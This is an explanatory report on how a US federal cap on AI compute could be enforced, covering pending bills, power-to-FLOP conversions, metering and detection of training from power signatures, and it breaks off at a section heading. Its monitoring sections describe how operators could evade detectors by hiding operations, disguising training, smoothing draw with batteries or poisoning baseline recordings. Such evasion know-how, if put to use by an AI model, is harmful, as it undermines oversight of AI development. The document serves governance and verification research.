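# Enforcing a US federal cap on AI compute: agencies, verification, liability and penalties

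## What is a federal cap on AI compute, and does one exist?

A federal cap on AI compute would be a legal limit on how much computing power companies in the United States may use for AI. No such cap exists. Several bills come close, either by halting data centre construction or by restricting the most capable models, but Congress has passed none of them. The bill that deals most directly with data centres contains no fine for violating it.

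"Compute" means both the computing work that goes into training and running AI models and the equipment available to do it. Neither is visible from outside a data centre. Electricity use is easier to observe, because every computation uses some and a large site needs either a high-capacity grid connection or its own power plant. A cap would therefore probably limit the electricity that data centres draw.

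### The basic terms

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) of power is large but no longer remarkable. Kirsten Stade's *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026) reports that the largest data centre of 2010, a single building in downtown Chicago, drew that much, and that the biggest sites now running draw as much as 2,000 MW.

Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which a site uses energy, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the total it uses over time. Running at full power, this 100 MW site uses 100 MWh every hour, or about 876,000 MWh a year. By Stade's conversion, it draws as much power as 80,000 homes. A legal limit of 100 MW would apply at every moment, while a limit of 876,000 MWh a year would let the company draw 150 MW for six months, perhaps to train a new model, and 50 MW for the other six.

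Some of the site's power goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. The rest reaches the computers and is called the IT load. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. If the site draws 100 MW and its PUE is 1.25, the IT load is 80 MW. Better cooling might lower the PUE to 1.1, which would raise the IT load to about 91 MW without changing the reading at the site's boundary.

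Those 80 MW power tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as GPUs and TPUs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP, so a site with half as many of the same chips can finish the same run in roughly twice the time.

Two common arrangements complicate this. The first is colocation, in which the company that runs the site, its operator, rents space and power to tenants who bring their own computers. The operator may own none of the chips. Five tenants might each hold 16 MW of the IT load, and the operator can meter each of them without knowing what any of them is computing. The second is behind-the-meter generation, which is electricity made on site. If gas turbines at the site supply 40 of the 100 MW, the utility's meter shows only 60. On-site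 generation may soon become more common. Fortune (2026) reported that in March President Trump invited the major technology companies to the White House to commit to developing their own power generation.

### What a cap could limit

Congress could put a ceiling on any of four quantities, and the 100 MW site would fare differently under each.

A freeze on new construction does not restrict the existing site's power use, so it may keep drawing its 100 MW indefinitely. Unless the freeze also covers upgrades, the operator may replace old accelerators with faster ones.

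A limit on power draw would apply to existing sites. If the limit were 50 MW per site, the operator of a 100 MW site would have to switch off half of it or move that half to another address. A company-wide limit would close this loophole, but someone would have to decide whether the power a colocation tenant uses counts toward the tenant's limit or the landlord's.

A national limit on AI power use would fix a total for the country, say 20,000 MW. No single company draws that much, so an agency would have to divide the total into allowances, either by auction or according to past use. A site that draws 100 MW would need allowances for that amount. The limit would hold only if the agency knew about every site, because any undeclared use would be in addition to the 20,000 MW.

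A limit on the FLOP of one training run doesn't depend on how much electricity a site uses. A site could operate day and night on small runs, or on answering users' questions (inference), without coming near the limit. A developer could also break the limit without any one site looking unusual, by linking several sites for a single large run.

FLOP figures already appear in bills, though mostly as triggers that determine who must comply with the rest of the law, rather than as limits on compute. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a bill, S. 2938, under which the Department of Energy would test any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could exceed that number as often as it liked, so long as it went through the testing. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress also used computing capacity to determine who had to comply, defining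 a "covered data center" as machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second.

### Two reasons for wanting one

Some people want a cap because they fear what advanced AI could do. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, expects that the present course will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the danger lies in one extremely capable model, the obvious thing to limit is the training run that would produce it, rather than the many modest data centres that serve chatbots.

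Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told reporters that the bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This automated research could consist of a great many small experiments, each well under any limit on a single run, so someone worried about it has reason to want a cap on a company's total compute.

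The other motive is resource use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 million MWh of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of global demand. It cites an International Energy Agency forecast of 945 million MWh by 2030. Food & Water Watch (2026), a campaign group that argues for a moratorium, counts more than 500 of the largest type of data centre in the United States and expects another 280 by 2028. These figures cover all data centres, not just those used for AI.

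Concern about strain on power grids and water supplies leads to a limit on data center sites, because the strain is local. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a survey of eleven jurisdictions, found that existing environmental rules also apply mostly to facilities and seldom to models. A limit on training FLOP would do little for a town whose substation is at capacity, because inference can use up that capacity too.

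People who want a cap to protect the grid and people who want one for AI safety can support the same bill for a long time before noticing that they disagree. As chips become more efficient, a fixed limit on megawatts allows more and more computing, which is good for the first group but close to a failure for the second, who care about what the computing produces. They also differ over what to count. A megawatt used for streaming video burdens the grid as much as one used for AI, but a safety regulator has no interest in it.

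### The data centre moratorium

The closest thing to a cap before Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026. It would freeze construction from the day of enactment, so nobody could begin or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre.

A site meets the Act's definition if it develops or operates AI models "at scale", which the Act does not quantify, or if it passes an equipment test. The equipment test requires a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, plus either liquid cooling or the ability to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The 100 MW site qualifies on both grounds. A 30 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting would qualify under the equipment test. A 5 MW site running AI models might qualify, depending on what "at scale"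 means.

The 20 MW figure helps determine which buildings the freeze covers. It does not cap a site's power use, so a site already drawing 500 MW could continue to do so. The Act counts connected or adjacent sites under common control as one, so a developer could not avoid the freeze by splitting a campus into 19 MW parcels. However, the Act does not define "upgrading". The freeze would limit computing capacity fairly tightly if replacing old accelerators with new ones in the same racks counts as an upgrade, but capacity could grow for years inside existing buildings if it counts as ordinary maintenance.

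The text reflects both motives. Its opening findings are nearly all about lost jobs and dangerous AI, and include warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the heads of the leading laboratories. The conditions for lifting the freeze combine federal approval of AI products before release with guarantees that new data centres will not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so in practice it would last until Congress chose to stop it. To keep the industry from moving abroad, the Act would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

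The Act's enforcement provisions are weak. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its energy and water use, and could issue subpoenas, send written questions and inspect sites. The Act sets no fines or criminal penalties. Its only stated sanction is to make future permits conditional on compliance, which would be a weak deterrent during a moratorium because nobody could build.

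### The superintelligence ban, and two drafts

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, focuses on AI models. A summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has rules in place, and penalties of up to prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill therefore provides for enforcement, but it is difficult to settle what it would enforce.

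The summary defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It contains no figure in FLOP, megawatts or chips. Lawyers could argue for a long time over whether some model already on sale meets the first half of that definition, so a regulator might prefer a measurable quantity. The bill's controls on advanced models short of superintelligence are more concrete. They apply to systems that meet certain technical requirements, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and companies would need federal authorisation to develop them. A FLOP threshold in such a rule would limit the size of training runs for as long as the pause lasts, since nobody could lawfully start a run above it. Once the department began granting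 approvals, the same threshold would determine which runs needed one.

The Limits to AI Act comes from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, an advocacy group that argues economies should stop growing. Stade's article presents the act as a step beyond the Sanders moratorium. It justifies the act by citing both the looming risk that AI escapes human control and the harm it says data centres already do through their energy and water use, air pollution and noise. This argument, along with the article's use of gigawatts to measure data centre growth, leads most naturally to a limit on power draw, for each site or for the country.

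The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a similar idea on 30 November. His measures include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Both proposals would limit the pace of AI development rather than compute itself. A regulator might enforce such a limit by rationing compute, for instance by restricting how much larger each training run can be than the last, but a company could satisfy Amodei's waiting period while running its accelerators at full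 power on something else.

### Where they stand after the elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent S. 4214 to its Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The House version is H.R. 9442. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* lists Demand Progress among the groups campaigning for both bills. The superintelligence ban also went to committee. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

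These bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce new bills under new numbers, whatever the result of the November elections. Sanders and Casar said in September that their ban should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back both chambers, and Casar was still promoting it on 30 November. Even a sympathetic Congress might face a veto from Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

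## Can electricity use stand in for AI compute?

Electricity use can roughly stand in for AI compute, though less well every year. A site's power draw gives an estimate of its computing capacity to within a factor of about three, which is close enough to tell a site that could train a leading model from one that could not. But chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, so a megawatt limit that is tight when Congress passes it will probably be loose five years later. An operator that wants to hide computing can also run many more operations at a given power reading than its declared work would suggest.

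### From megawatts to FLOP

Take the 100 MW site again, with a PUE of 1.2. Suppose that each accelerator, together with its share of the server around it, needs 1.4 kW and can do 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Real training runs fall well short of that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Assume that they reach 40% of it, a figure that engineers call utilisation. A run of 100 days then works out like this:

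1. Divide the facility's power by its PUE to get the IT load: 100 MW ÷ 1.2 = 83.3 MW.
2. Divide the IT load by the power per accelerator to get the number of accelerators: 83.3 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 59,500.
3. Multiply that number by FLOP per second, utilisation and seconds: 59,500 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million = about 2×10^26 FLOP.

That is twice the 10^26 operations at which S. 2938 would require testing, and the site would pass that threshold on day 49. A 20 MW site, at the edge of the moratorium bill's equipment test, would hold about 11,900 of the same accelerators and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 24 days. Reaching 10^26 would take it eight months, which is slow for a commercial developer but possible for a patient one.

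Utilisation and power per accelerator are among the less certain inputs. The 100-day total would fall to 1.5×10^26 at 30% utilisation and rise to 2.6×10^26 at 50%. Power per accelerator is hard to pin down because equipment seldom draws its full rated power. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes a test in which a computer with eight advanced GPUs drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a large model, or about 1 kW per GPU. At that rate the site could run about 84,000 accelerators, before allowing for network switches.

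Newer chips change the answer more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculated the power overhead of data centres built around Nvidia's GB200 system. For each watt the GPUs use, the servers use 1.53 W in total. Switches and other equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4 at peak load, bringing the total to 2.44 W at the site boundary. Nvidia rates each of these GPUs at about 1.2 kW and 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Each GPU therefore needs 2.9 kW of facility power, so the 100 MW site could run about 34,000 of them. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would do 2.9×10^26 FLOP. With the PUE of 1.2 from the first example, the total would be 3.4×10^26 FLOP, two-thirds more than the older chips could do on the same electricity.

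The phrase "16-bit" matters because chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 as 19.5 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers. A cap written in operations would have to state which format it counts, or how to weigh one against another. Otherwise the same chip, running at full speed, could exceed the limit or fall well under it depending on a software setting.

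The calculation also works in reverse, from chips to electricity. Epoch AI adds up the rated power of every AI chip the major manufacturers have sold, multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover overhead, and estimates that running all of them would have taken about 30,000 MW as of 2025.

### How fast the conversion goes out of date

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading accelerators had doubled about every two years. Its overview *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. If that rate continues, a fixed power limit would allow 2.7 times as much computing after three years (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4) and 5.4 times as much after five.

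Better algorithms also let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, though they don't change how many operations a megawatt can power. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates this gain at around 1.6 times a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data, and notes that some earlier estimates were higher. Even at the lower rate, better algorithms would weaken a cap faster than better chips would.

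The table applies both rates to the 100 MW site and its 100-day run. "Effective" FLOP means the number of operations that would be needed to get the same result with today's algorithms.

| | Today | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP under a fixed 100 MW limit | 2.1×10^26 | 5.6×10^26 | 1.1×10^27 |
| Effective FLOP under the same limit | 2.1×10^26 | 2.3×10^27 | 1.2×10^28 |
| Limit that would hold FLOP steady | 100 MW | 36 MW | 19 MW |
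| Limit that would hold effective FLOP steady | 100 MW | 9 MW | 2 MW |

These figures are for a site that always runs the latest chips, but a real site would lag behind. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes that AI accelerators stay in service for five years. A site that replaced a fifth of them each year would always be a couple of years behind the best hardware, but its computing would still grow by about 40% a year once the cycle was under way. A cap might shorten the cycle, since a company that cannot get more power has a strong reason to retire inefficient chips early.

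The 40% rate could also be wrong. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every three years, which is about 26% a year. At that rate the cap would erode more slowly, but a fixed limit would still allow twice as much computing after three years and 3.2 times as much after five.

### A falling cap, a chip cap, or both

Congress could write a limit that shrinks each year. Holding raw computing steady against a 40% annual efficiency gain would mean cutting the megawatts by 29% a year, which would take the 100 MW site to 36 MW in three years. But a schedule fixed in law relies on a forecast. If efficiency grew at only 26% a year, the same schedule would reduce the country's AI computing by 10% annually, perhaps unintentionally. An agency could avoid this by resetting the limit each year from published chip specifications, though companies would then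 lobby over the calculation every year.

Offsetting algorithmic progress as well would be much harder, because the limit would have to fall by 55% a year, to 2 MW after five years. It's difficult to imagine any legislature ordering that. It would also shut down most of the inference that ordinary users depend on, because a power limit applies to a site's whole load, not just to training. A megawatt cap can plausibly keep pace with hardware improvements, but regulators would need something else to address algorithmic progress, such as tests of what the finished models can do.

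On its own, a limit on the number of accelerators would loosen nearly as fast as a limit on electricity use. The older Epoch AI analysis found that the speed of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.3 years. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips could have 2.5 times the computing power after three years and 4.5 times after five. Chips are also awkward to count, since manufacturers increasingly put several pieces of silicon into one package. Smith and colleagues report that market analysts have already met this problem and forecast sales of future high-end GPUs in equivalents of an existing Nvidia model, the B300, based on how much silicon each product contains.

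A regulator could cap the combined rated speed of a company's accelerators, in FLOP per second. A faster chip would then use more of the allowance, so hardware progress would no longer weaken the limit. This is probably the best single measure for people who want a cap for safety reasons. But it requires a reliable inventory of chips, which is hard to keep because chips are small, valuable and easy to move.

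The argument for limiting both rated speed and power is that a power limit makes the inventory harder to falsify, even though it does little to slow growth that the speed limit already controls. A site that reports 10,000 accelerators but draws 100 MW would have to explain why it uses so much power. For people whose concern is the grid, a fixed limit in megawatts is enough on its own.

### Where to put the meter

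How much computing a 100 MW limit allows depends on where the power is measured. By Epoch AI's ratios, a site that draws 100 MW at its boundary delivers about 71 MW to its computing equipment, 63 MW to its servers and 41 MW to its GPUs.

The utility connection is the easiest place to measure, because a meter is already there and an outside company reads it. That meter misses electricity generated on site, so an inspector would need a second meter on the generators. It also counts electricity used for cooling, so an operator who cut power usage effectiveness (PUE, total facility energy divided by computing energy) from 1.4 to 1.2 could run 17% more accelerators under the same limit. That incentive would be welcome in a policy meant to save energy, but it would be a loophole in a cap meant to limit AI.

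Measuring the IT load directly removes that loophole. EU rules already require this for data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, according to Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2025) in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*. EU operators take the reading at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed equipment that feeds the computers, or at the distribution units downstream of it. American operators could presumably do the same, but an inspector would have to enter the building to check the wiring, particularly for equipment that bypassed the meter.

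Ebert and colleagues recommend metering each server and adding up the readings for the machines a developer uses. That suits a colocation site, where the operator already needs separate figures for each tenant. They cite a 2023 industry survey in which 66% of data centres could track power at least rack by rack, and about a third could track it for individual servers. They advise against using the sensors inside GPUs to measure total energy, since these miss most of the other equipment. But their aim is honest reporting of energy use for climate policy, and a regulator who expected cheating might prefer one well-guarded meter to several thousand that the operator maintains.

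The law would also have to specify whether the cap applies to peak or average draw. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about 50% of the grid capacity they contract for, because they keep spare capacity for maintenance and breakdowns. A site with a 100 MW connection may average 50 MW. Its operator could raise consumption well above that without breaking a cap on connection size, while a cap on metered use would limit consumption without requiring a smaller connection.

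Average power use is a better guide to what a site is doing. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% of their capacity when training and, in 2030, at 20% when serving users, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If the draw rises in a straight line from idle to full load, the same servers would average 84% of their rated power when training and 36% when serving users. An operator could therefore switch a whole building from chatbots to training without raising its rated capacity, and its monthly energy use would more than double, though a rise in the chatbot's popularity might have the same effect. A limit on energy would constrain the switch to training, whereas a limit on peak power might not. But an energy limit allows short bursts above the average, so a regulator worried about large training runs would want to limit both.

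### How much hidden work fits under one reading

Everything so far assumes that the operator runs its chips in the usual way. To see what happens if it doesn't, Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy an A100 used per operation across different number formats, data values and memory locations. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the spread came from the number format, which alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. The data values changed it by a factor of nearly two, since multiplying zeros flips fewer transistors.

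This gives a dishonest operator room to hide work. Suppose that it declares a certain number of operations and the inspector confirms that they took place. The inspector doesn't know exactly what those operations cost, so must accept any reading up to the most expensive honest explanation. The operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on something else. Kimpson and colleagues call the largest amount of hidden work β, as a fraction of everything the chip could have done in the declared format during the same period. It is the smaller of two quantities:

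- the energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b
- the time limit: (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The term b covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is how much faster hidden work can run than declared work.

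On the A100, declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and hidden 8-bit work used as little as 0.51. This puts b at about 0.26, and γ is 2. More declared work gives the operator more energy to divert but less time to use it. These two limits meet when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. At that point β is 1.16, which means the power reading could not rule out 16% more hidden operations than the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic if it had done nothing else.

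This is a worst case, and perhaps an unfair one, because it combines the values of every quantity that most favour the cheat, and the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which train nothing. A schedule the researchers actually built to match the expected energy hid 0.41. When they gave the inspector more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, the bound fell to 0.059. The measurements also come from single chips, not a whole site.

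A company can't get around a limit on electricity by hiding operations, because hidden operations use power like any others. But hiding them makes the conversion from electricity to compute less reliable, so an inspector can't tell from the meter whether the company stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

### Telling AI from other computing

A cap on the total power of data centres would not need to distinguish AI from other uses, but it would restrict them all. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that AI accounted for only 10% to 20% of data centres' energy use in 2024.

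If the cap covers only AI, the simplest sign of AI use is how much power goes into each rack. interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a study of European AI infrastructure, gives 5 to 15 kW for a rack in a traditional data centre and 30 to 120 kW for one full of accelerators. Rack power therefore distinguishes an AI developer from a web-hosting company quite well, but not from a weather agency with a modern supercomputer. It could also miss some AI computing, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) also rely on ordinary processors, storage and databases, as Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*. Whether those servers count as AI is a legal question that metering can't settle.

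More detailed power measurements can help identify AI workloads. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 AI models, each in training and in use, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. They have published the recordings. The result is encouraging evidence that AI computing draws power differently from other computing, but it comes from one chip running one job at a time, and a large site runs thousands of jobs at once.

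### Telling training from inference

A cap on total computing need not distinguish training from inference, but a limit on training runs must, and differences in power use can help. To train a model, a chip runs data forward through it, works backward to find how each part contributed to the error, and then updates the model's internal numbers. Inference involves only the forward step. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update stood out most clearly, because the chip is then moving data rather than calculating, so its power draw dips.

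*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already produce once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use, with no external probe. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged 3.1% of the samples that were not training. If all 59,500 accelerators at the 100 MW site were doing inference and the errors fell evenly, about 1,800 of them would look like training at any given moment. A regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm, or look for groups of chips that trip it together, but would then miss some training.

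A meter on the whole building would be far more practical. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate at the same time, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Utility billing meters typically record use every 15 minutes or every hour, so this would require new but not unusual equipment.

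However, Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data. They based the training signal on published measurements but had to design the inference signal themselves, and they have not yet tested the detector on a real facility. The detector also responds to any regular cycle in the right range. Inference on large batches of documents might produce such a cycle, and the power management of some chips does. The rhythm alone also doesn't show how large a run is, so a facility permitted to do small training runs could set off the alarm without breaking the law.

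### When the operator does not cooperate

Accuracy falls when an operator tries to disguise a workload. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. It caught every disguise it had already seen, but only 43% to 87% of new ones from an opponent who had studied its inner workings. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier caught at least 99% of three types of disguise that it had not trained on, but only 48% to 88% of a fourth, which mixed small updates into a stream of inference. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

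Disguising training also takes more time and computing, which may matter more than the detection rates. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the simulated facility, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but a day of continuous monitoring still exposed 87% of the runs. In a trial with a very small model, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. Under a power cap, the extra electricity would count against the operator's own allowance, so a company that hid a run this way would need about twice the electricity for it and would have to hide the extra use as well.

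A large battery between the chips and the meter is a more serious problem. It could charge when the chips draw less power and discharge when they draw more, so that the meter shows steady demand, without slowing training. Operators may well install such batteries simply to protect the grid from rapid swings in demand. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. Either would work only if the inspector knew the building's wiring well.

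A data centre's operator could also falsify the readings. Those that Rahman and Tajdari used pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replace them with a recording of something harmless. Rahman and Tajdari say their result depends on tamper-resistant hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues say does not yet exist. A cloud company checking its customers has less of this problem because the customers don't control the underlying machines. For a government inspecting the cloud company itself, an external probe is safer, but putting one on every chip would require 59,500 probes at the example site and probably inspectors there all the time.

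Another approach compares the chip's behaviour with what the operator says it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and built a model of permitted work without showing it any examples of training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of prohibited training samples, disguised or not. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Across 59,500 chips, that rate would produce more than 6,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine evidence from many chips before anyone acted on an alarm.

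The method depends on the quality of the recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out some legitimate activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, and they soon notice. But Kimpson found that an operator who secretly ran training during the recording session could cause the monitor to treat training as normal and stay silent. In some cases, the monitor still passed a test with openly declared training but missed hidden training. Inspectors would have to control the chips and software during the recordings, which requires much more access than reading a meter at the site boundary.

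## Which federal agency could monitor power use?

No federal agency could monitor compliance with a cap on data centre power today. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate power grid, comes closest and may soon gain direct authority over the largest sites. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics office, will probably have the best data within a year or two, but a confidentiality law would stop it from using that data against anyone. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, Congress almost certainly can't protect the head of any enforcement agency from dismissal by the president.

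### What the job requires

If the 100 MW site got 40 MW from its own gas turbines, an agency would need both the utility's meter readings and a legal right to readings from the turbines. Non-disclosure agreements between utilities and data centre companies could make the utility's readings harder to obtain. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054) would void such agreements where they block required reports, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

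The agency would also need electrical engineers to judge whether the readings make sense, and inspectors to trace the wiring. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year to a new survey of data centres. Inspecting 1,400 sites every year would take about 120 full-time inspectors if two of them spent a week at each site and another week writing it up. Stationing two inspectors permanently at each of the country's 500 or so largest data centres would take about 1,000, plus managers and staff to cover holidays.

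Some of these inspectors would need security clearances, because companies run classified government work in data centres and could otherwise turn inspectors away. Either the agency or a partner that acts on its findings must also have the power to punish a breach.

The agency should also be independent of the companies it inspects and of officials whose job is to help those companies grow. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

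### The Energy Information Administration

The EIA collects a lot of data on electricity but little on who uses it. EIA (2025) describes ten electric power surveys, which collect data from the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell power. The surveys that cover utilities' sales tend to sort customers only into broad groups such as residential, commercial and industrial (Grist, *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest*), so a data centre's consumption is counted in a larger total.

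According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the Senate passed 62–33 on 19 November, would make utilities report their sales to data centres separately. That would improve the national total. But a utility that serves six data centres could report one figure for all of them, which wouldn't reveal whether any single site had broken a limit.

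Under a second plan, the EIA would survey data centres directly. On 27 November it proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would start in 2027 and cover the previous year. The notice leaves open whether companies must answer, but in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) set out a plan for voluntary pilots followed by a mandatory national survey. The pilots began with EIA's list of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. They collect data on annual electricity use, on-site generation and PUE, which is most of what someone enforcing a power cap would want to know.

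Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) argues that Congress should go further and require the EIA to collect separate figures for computers, cooling, training and inference. Even these figures would be little help in catching violations quickly if they arrived once a year. A company could exceed its limit in February 2027 without the EIA learning of it until 2028.

### Why the EIA would make a poor police force

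The EIA plans to publish only aggregate results from the new survey, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). If an agency collects data under a CIPSEA pledge, it may use information that identifies a respondent for statistical purposes only. An employee who wilfully discloses such information can go to prison for up to five years. If a company with a 100 MW limit reported using 130 MW, the EIA's statisticians would know about the breach but could not tell the officials responsible for stopping it.

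This conflict is older than CIPSEA. Dissenting from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), Justice Powell described how the EIA compelled 27 energy companies to answer 7,200 requests about their operations, and how the Energy Department passed the answers to antitrust enforcers who asked for them.

About ten years later the EIA took the opposite side when the Justice Department, which was investigating oil companies for price-fixing, asked for data on individual companies. The EIA refused, and the investigation closed without the data, according to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2005). In March 1991 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the law required the EIA to give company data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use. The EIA continued to cite that opinion in its notices.

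CIPSEA, which Congress first passed in 2002, overrides the opinion for surveys that carry its confidentiality pledge. The EIA could therefore collect power figures on a form without the pledge and share them with an enforcer, but it couldn't share figures it had collected under the pledge.

Statisticians want to keep survey answers from regulators because they think businesses will otherwise lie or stay silent. Anderson and Seltzer trace the argument to Carroll Wright, who founded the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the nineteenth century. One of Wright's successors, Ethelbert Stewart, reportedly told a congressional committee chair who threatened to subpoena carmakers' survey answers, "You do, and I'll burn them first." But during the First World War, officials used answers to the 1910 census to prosecute draft dodgers, even though President Taft had promised that nobody would be harmed by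 answering.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 400 data centre projects a survey of over 250 questions and promised to keep individual answers confidential. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish each project's answers, but only six had agreed by 3 December.

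The 95% may not be due to secrecy alone, because the companies had another reason to cooperate. The governor had paused approvals of large new projects until the audit was finished, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Some of the reluctance to publish came from fear of revealing exact locations. An operator might well let a regulator see its power use if competitors and the public couldn't.

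### FERC and the reliability corporation

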